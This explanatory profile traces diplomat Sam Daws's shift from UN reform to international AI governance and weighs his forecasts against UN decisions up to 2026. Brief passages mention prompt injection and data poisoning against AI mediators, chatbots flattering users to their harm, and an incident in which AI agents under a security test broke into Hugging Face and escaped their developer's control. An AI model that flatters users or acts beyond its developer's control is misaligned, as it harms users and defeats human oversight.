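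In the Together First report, Daws had been open to radical ideas. He saw "potential value in the contrarian view" if its advocates could explain how they would win support for it. For the longer term, he quoted the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around", and that someone should therefore keep alternatives alive until the impossible becomes inevitable. Daws thought this could take decades and suited universities and government research units better than a campaign that wanted visible results.

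In September 2020, Daws chaired a Chatham House webinar on the UN's anniversary. Mandeep Tiwana, of the civil society alliance CIVICUS, had proposed a UN parliamentary assembly and a right for citizens to petition the UN. Daws picked out an audience question about who would champion such changes, describing it as a move "from the what to the how", and asked Tiwana who his allies would be. Tiwana replied that the changes would need democracies with visionary leaders, but did not name any.

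One World Trust's *Fixing things faster accelerated global action* identifies a problem with waiting for a crisis, which is that an extreme one could spread too fast for anyone to contain. Daws wrote that societies may "break down" or "break through" after a crisis, depending largely on how unequal they are and how accountable their institutions are. Having a good plan ready beforehand would not determine which of these happens.

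The disagreement is sharpest on climate change. Lopez-Claros and colleagues want a binding limit on greenhouse gases, with duties that courts or other bodies could enforce. The economist Kemal Derviş, in Brookings' *Keep climate commitments voluntary*, considered such a global treaty "well beyond reach". Both sides could be right, since a binding treaty may be unattainable and voluntary pledges inadequate. Daws made a strong case on the first point but had no real answer to the second beyond working for more ambition. His approach is less risky, though. If a modest reform falls short, states can still build on it, whereas a failed attempt to replace the UN could leave it weaker than before.

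In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. In *Bridging the Governance Gap*, the last chapter of their book, Lopez-Claros and his co-authors say that they would rather improve the UN than start again. Supporters of a new Charter have also begun to plan how to achieve one. A coalition launched in Nairobi in May 2024 has a timetable of five to ten years, according to Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, and Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, focuses on how to organise the negotiations. At an event covered in Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026), the legal scholar Tenia Kyriazi said that formal amendment faces strict legal limits but that practice can change while the text stays the same. Daws and Sievers had found this with abstentions in the Security Council. States had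 still never used Article 109 when a further coalition formed in 2025 to press for a review conference, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Article 109*.

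## The move into AI governance and the Oxford post

AI was a small part of Daws's policy papers of 2019 and 2021. By June 2024 it was his main subject, and the notices for his Oxford talks date the change to within about a year.

On 3 May 2023 Daws spoke at Oxford's Department of International Development about the UN at a time of geopolitical division. The University of Oxford notice listed questions on mistrust between North and South, China's growing role, minilateral forums, and whether the UN could harness science and technology. Neither the notice nor the biography in it mentions AI, though it may have come up under the last of these. On 5 June 2024 he gave a seminar at Nuffield College on multilateral institutions and AI. The biography that the Department of International Development published with the notice for that seminar described the international governance of AI as his "current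 policy focus".

The earliest AI work he has described also dates from 2023. In 2024 he recalled that he had "worked a bit" with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, training diplomats from developing countries on AI governance at the UN missions of Kenya and Costa Rica. His own remark is the only evidence for the training, though his profiles also list him as a former strategic adviser to the institute. He had long taught diplomats how to work within the UN, but AI governance was a new subject for him. He was studying AI himself at about the same time, and in June 2024 he was still completing the AI programme at Oxford's Saïd Business School.

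No source gives the date he became Senior Advisor to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The June 2024 biography lists much smaller roles but not this one, which suggests he took it up later. However, the Oxford DPIR profile has almost the same text and also omits the post, so perhaps nobody had updated the wording. He was using the title by 20 February 2026, when he introduced himself with it at a conference in India.

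He was probably working with people from the Initiative before he had the title. In May 2024 he said that he and some Oxford colleagues would help organise an AI governance day the following week in Geneva, at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. ITU's report on the event, *AI Governance Day*, features Robert Trager, who co-directs the Initiative.

### The Initiative and his task there

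The Initiative helps governments and other institutions develop regulation, technical safeguards and international standards for the most advanced AI systems. It also trains graduates for careers in the field. Trager specialises in international relations, and his co-director, Michael Osborne, works on machine learning.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* sets out three themes: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war. It also explains why international rules are harder to make than domestic ones. States compete, so each worries that an agreement will favour its rivals, and they differ greatly in ideology, style of government and economic system. The Initiative has published work on how states could check that others were keeping an AI agreement.

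Daws's role is diplomatic. According to his Oxford Martin School profile, he is mapping what the UN and fourteen other bodies are doing about AI, and where they could coordinate their policies or make their rules compatible. The other bodies include the G7, the European Union (EU), the African Union, the Gulf Cooperation Council and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, shows why such a map is needed. It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G20's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety. Seven countries, all rich, had joined every one, while 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the African group. But the count left out purely regional initiatives, and many of the bodies on Daws's list are regional. A map that included them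 might show that some of the 118 were more active than the count suggests.

*Pragmatic pluralism*, a similar Cambridge study by Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), examined AI policy in four of the bodies in Daws's mapping: the African Union, the G20, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Daws's profile lists no publication from his mapping, so outsiders cannot yet judge it.

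The Initiative's influence is also hard to assess from outside. Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) credits it with shaping debates at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States, and reports that its affiliates hold senior posts at the EU's AI Office. This is the School's account of its own programme, and it does not mention Daws.

He is also senior adviser to DiploAI, a company that uses AI to analyse regulations for manufacturers, and founding director of multilateral.ai, a policy network on diplomacy. He is a consultant to the Saïd Business School on governments, international organisations and AI governance. In 2025 Wenzhou Business College in China made him an honorary professor. According to his Oxford Martin School profile, he received the title for his contribution to understanding between China and the West on AI governance.

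### The OxPeace talk

Daws gave the fullest statement of his views on AI in a May 2024 talk at a conference of OxPeace, Oxford's peace studies network. Oxford University published a recording of the talk. In the roughly twenty minutes he had, he covered about ten kinds of risk, then governance and the uses of AI in peacemaking.

Daws expected governance to develop "in a patchwork way" because AI has both military and civilian uses, which makes states cautious about what they share, and because power is now spread among more states. He therefore expected most regulation to be national or regional, like the EU's AI Act. International principles would guide it, and talks between pairs of states, such as the United States and China, would build trust. He also saw the speed of AI development as a difficulty, and repeated a comparison between writing safety standards for AI and setting design standards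 for a car that is already moving.

The talk partly filled the gap that his 2019 report had left on new technology. He now looked to institutions in other fields for models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps states use civil nuclear power and also monitors them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings scientists and officials together to assess the evidence. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) agrees safety standards that states then implement with the industry.

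Daws spent longer on culture than most speakers on international rules might have, perhaps because of his degree in anthropology. Computing power and skilled designers are concentrated in a few countries, so he thought AI models would reflect those countries' idea of a good life. Indigenous knowledge often has little or no presence online, and women in poorer countries have less access to phones and computers, so training data represents both poorly. He compared this with medicine, where researchers designed drugs mainly around men's bodies and later found that the drugs affected women differently.

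He acknowledged that his remedy, wider input from the Global South, might bring more conservative views about women and LGBTQ people. He ended by calling for AI to embody "universal values of equity, fairness, transparency", but did not explain what designers should do when those values conflict with local ones.

He returned to the subject in February 2026, at the session in India where he used his Oxford title. Speaking from the audience, he asked how the models that inform negotiations could draw on the world's different cultures. The transcript in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) spells his name "Dawes", but the speaker says he worked for Annan, the Foreign Office and the Cabinet Office, which identifies him as Daws.

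Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, answered that culture is expressed through language, so models should be trained on more languages. She recalled a Namibian negotiator who found UNESCO's draft text on AI ethics too individualistic compared with the philosophy of Ubuntu, "I am because you are". More languages would help with ideas missing from a model's training data, but would not settle the conflict Daws had raised in 2024, because a model trained on both views may still have to favour one.

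### AI for small foreign ministries

In the OxPeace talk, Daws suggested that AI could help countries with tiny foreign ministries, such as the Pacific state of Palau, by summarising the whole American or Chinese position on climate change for their diplomats and drafting speeches for their ministers. He had discussed such tools with several foreign ministries, which were worried about bias and the security of their information.

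Ramos's experience supports the idea. The negotiations on UNESCO's AI ethics text involved 193 countries and produced 55,000 comments, and she thought AI could have helped by mapping each country's position. But such tools may not make negotiations more equal, because a large ministry can use them too and has far more confidential material to feed into them. When another member of the audience in India asked about unequal access to data, Michael McQuade of Harvard's Belfer Center, who was chairing, agreed that AI would change the balance of power.

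Daws also asked the panel how to protect an AI mediator from "data poisoning" (corrupting the material a model learns from) and "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in the text it reads). Ramos recommended asking which sources an answer relied on and testing the tools continually. McQuade accepted that hostile negotiations made poisoning a real possibility, but nobody offered a specific defence.

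### Present harms and artificial general intelligence

In the OxPeace talk, Daws described the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI becoming smarter than people and no longer sharing their values and interests. He called it a "worthwhile area to look at", but feared it would distract from immediate problems such as discrimination and AI's effect on the climate.

He gave no evidence for the distraction, which is not inevitable because people can worry about both. The UN's scientific panel on AI has so far studied both. Its first report, in July 2026, documented links between flattering chatbots and severe harm to mental health. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a press release in which the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm,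 "either on its own or due to malicious users".

Governments do not seem to have been distracted either. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations before the UN's July meeting on AI, in which governments put help building their own capacity first and most other groups put safety first. The panel's broad remit and these consultations on UN priorities are not evidence about newspapers or research budgets, where Daws's concern might have more force.

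Present and future risks have also become harder to tell apart. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents did not need to be smarter than people in every respect to escape their developer's control. Anyone focusing on immediate harms in late 2026 would have to include this kind of failure.

Daws's second reservation was that billions might be spent on branches of AI that remained "too stupid or inaccurate to be of value". He meant only some branches, and had opened the talk by predicting that AI would disappoint in some areas and surprise people in others. For the leading general-purpose systems, the worry has not held up. The UN panel found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Daws was more accurate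 in predicting, in the same talk, that tens of millions of agents would soon be working on people's behalf.

Organisations can still waste money on capable AI systems. Webb (2026) observes in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?* that many tools never get beyond the pilot stage, and recommends involving the communities concerned from the outset. At the session in India, Robyn Scott of Apolitical, which trains public servants, described a survey of 5,000 people in which about 70 per cent of leaders had AI pilots or planned to start them that year, but only 45 per cent had any plan to evaluate them.

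### What the UN decided

Daws also predicted that Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI would probably propose new institutions modelled on those in other fields, and he picked out the three most discussed. He expected the report in July 2024, but it appeared in September, with seven recommendations.

| Model | What Daws described | What the advisory body recommended | What member states set up |
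|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists and officials tracking AI together | An international scientific panel | A panel of 40 experts |
| ICAO | International standards, applied nationally with industry | An exchange to register standards, debate them and find gaps | No standards exchange in the August 2025 resolution |
| IAEA | Help with capacity, plus monitoring and enforcement | A capacity network and a global fund, with stronger powers left for later | An annual dialogue that covers capacity but has no power to enforce |

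Daws was right about the scientific panel, for which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI named the IPCC as a precedent, but he otherwise expected bolder proposals than the body made. It was mindful of how hard it is to build large international institutions, and preferred a light network with a small office in the UN Secretariat. It added that AI might one day need monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more acute. Daws's 2019 advice, to build on what existed and avoid grand designs, would have been a better guide to the outcome than his 2024 forecast. The three models were already widely discussed, so getting one right took little foresight.

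In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states adopted two of the seven ideas: the panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. They agreed the details by consensus in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military uses of AI, which Daws thought made states most cautious. The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, whereas the advisory body had wanted two meetings a year.

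Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that the General Assembly appointed the 40 members from a list drawn from more than 2,600 candidates. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political pressure. He explained that a panel that gets the balance wrong loses its authority. In July 2026 the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, saying that these would politicise the evidence.

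The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. At a policy discussion later that month, several participants saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape the rules, while others found it abstract and could not see what would come next. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) noted that by September governments and companies still did not agree on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them.

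The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities, and the General Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue. One participant in the July discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. So far, Daws's general expectation of a patchwork has proved more accurate than his forecast of new institutions.

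### China and Asia

The patchwork is useful only if its parts fit together, which for Daws means including China. In the OxPeace talk he said China was very concerned about exclusion from bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that had written AI principles without it. China was therefore promoting its own global initiative and working on AI through minilateral forums. He praised the United States for inclusively handling a General Assembly resolution on AI that spring, which more than 130 countries, including China, had co-sponsored.

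In April 2026 he made a similar case in two Chinese state media outlets. CGTN's video interview *A roadmap for AI governance, starting in Asia?* (2026) presents him as arguing that a roadmap for governing AI already exists and that Asia and China are a "key breakthrough". His reasoning is clearer in *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent* (Li, 2026), a China Daily article published twelve days later that quotes him. Daws said that EU, US and Chinese legislation was highly similar on testing systems, deploying them safely and monitoring their performance. He saw ASEAN's AI safety network and the UN's new mechanisms as workable routes to global cooperation.

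State media have an interest in a British expert who sees China's rules as close to the West's. But Daws had been arguing for cooperation with China since at least 2021, so there is no reason to think he adapted his views to suit the outlet.

His claim about legislation holds more for the topics the rules cover than for what they require. The risk categories used in international safety reports appear in Chinese AI law. In June 2026, however, an American executive order set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to advanced models, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The EU then postponed its requirements for high-risk AI by sixteen months. Both decisions came after Daws spoke and weakened the similarity.

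His case is stronger on Southeast Asia. In 2024 he predicted that ASEAN would be a "very powerful actor" on AI, and that Malaysia would use its 2025 chairmanship to strengthen the organisation. ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration establishing the safety network in October 2025, according to ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026). The declaration is only a start, but it gives the region its own institution to build on.

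There is less support for China as the leader of a global system. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. No Western state joined, and few African ones did. Speakers at the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments, and suggested that China had done more for other countries by releasing open AI models. The United States had gathered 34 other countries behind a joint statement on AI that favoured growth. Several participants feared that the division between the two camps would harden.

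Britain may soon have a chance to try the kind of coordination that Daws is studying. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, urges the government to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, and argues that the government will need the support of both the United States and China.
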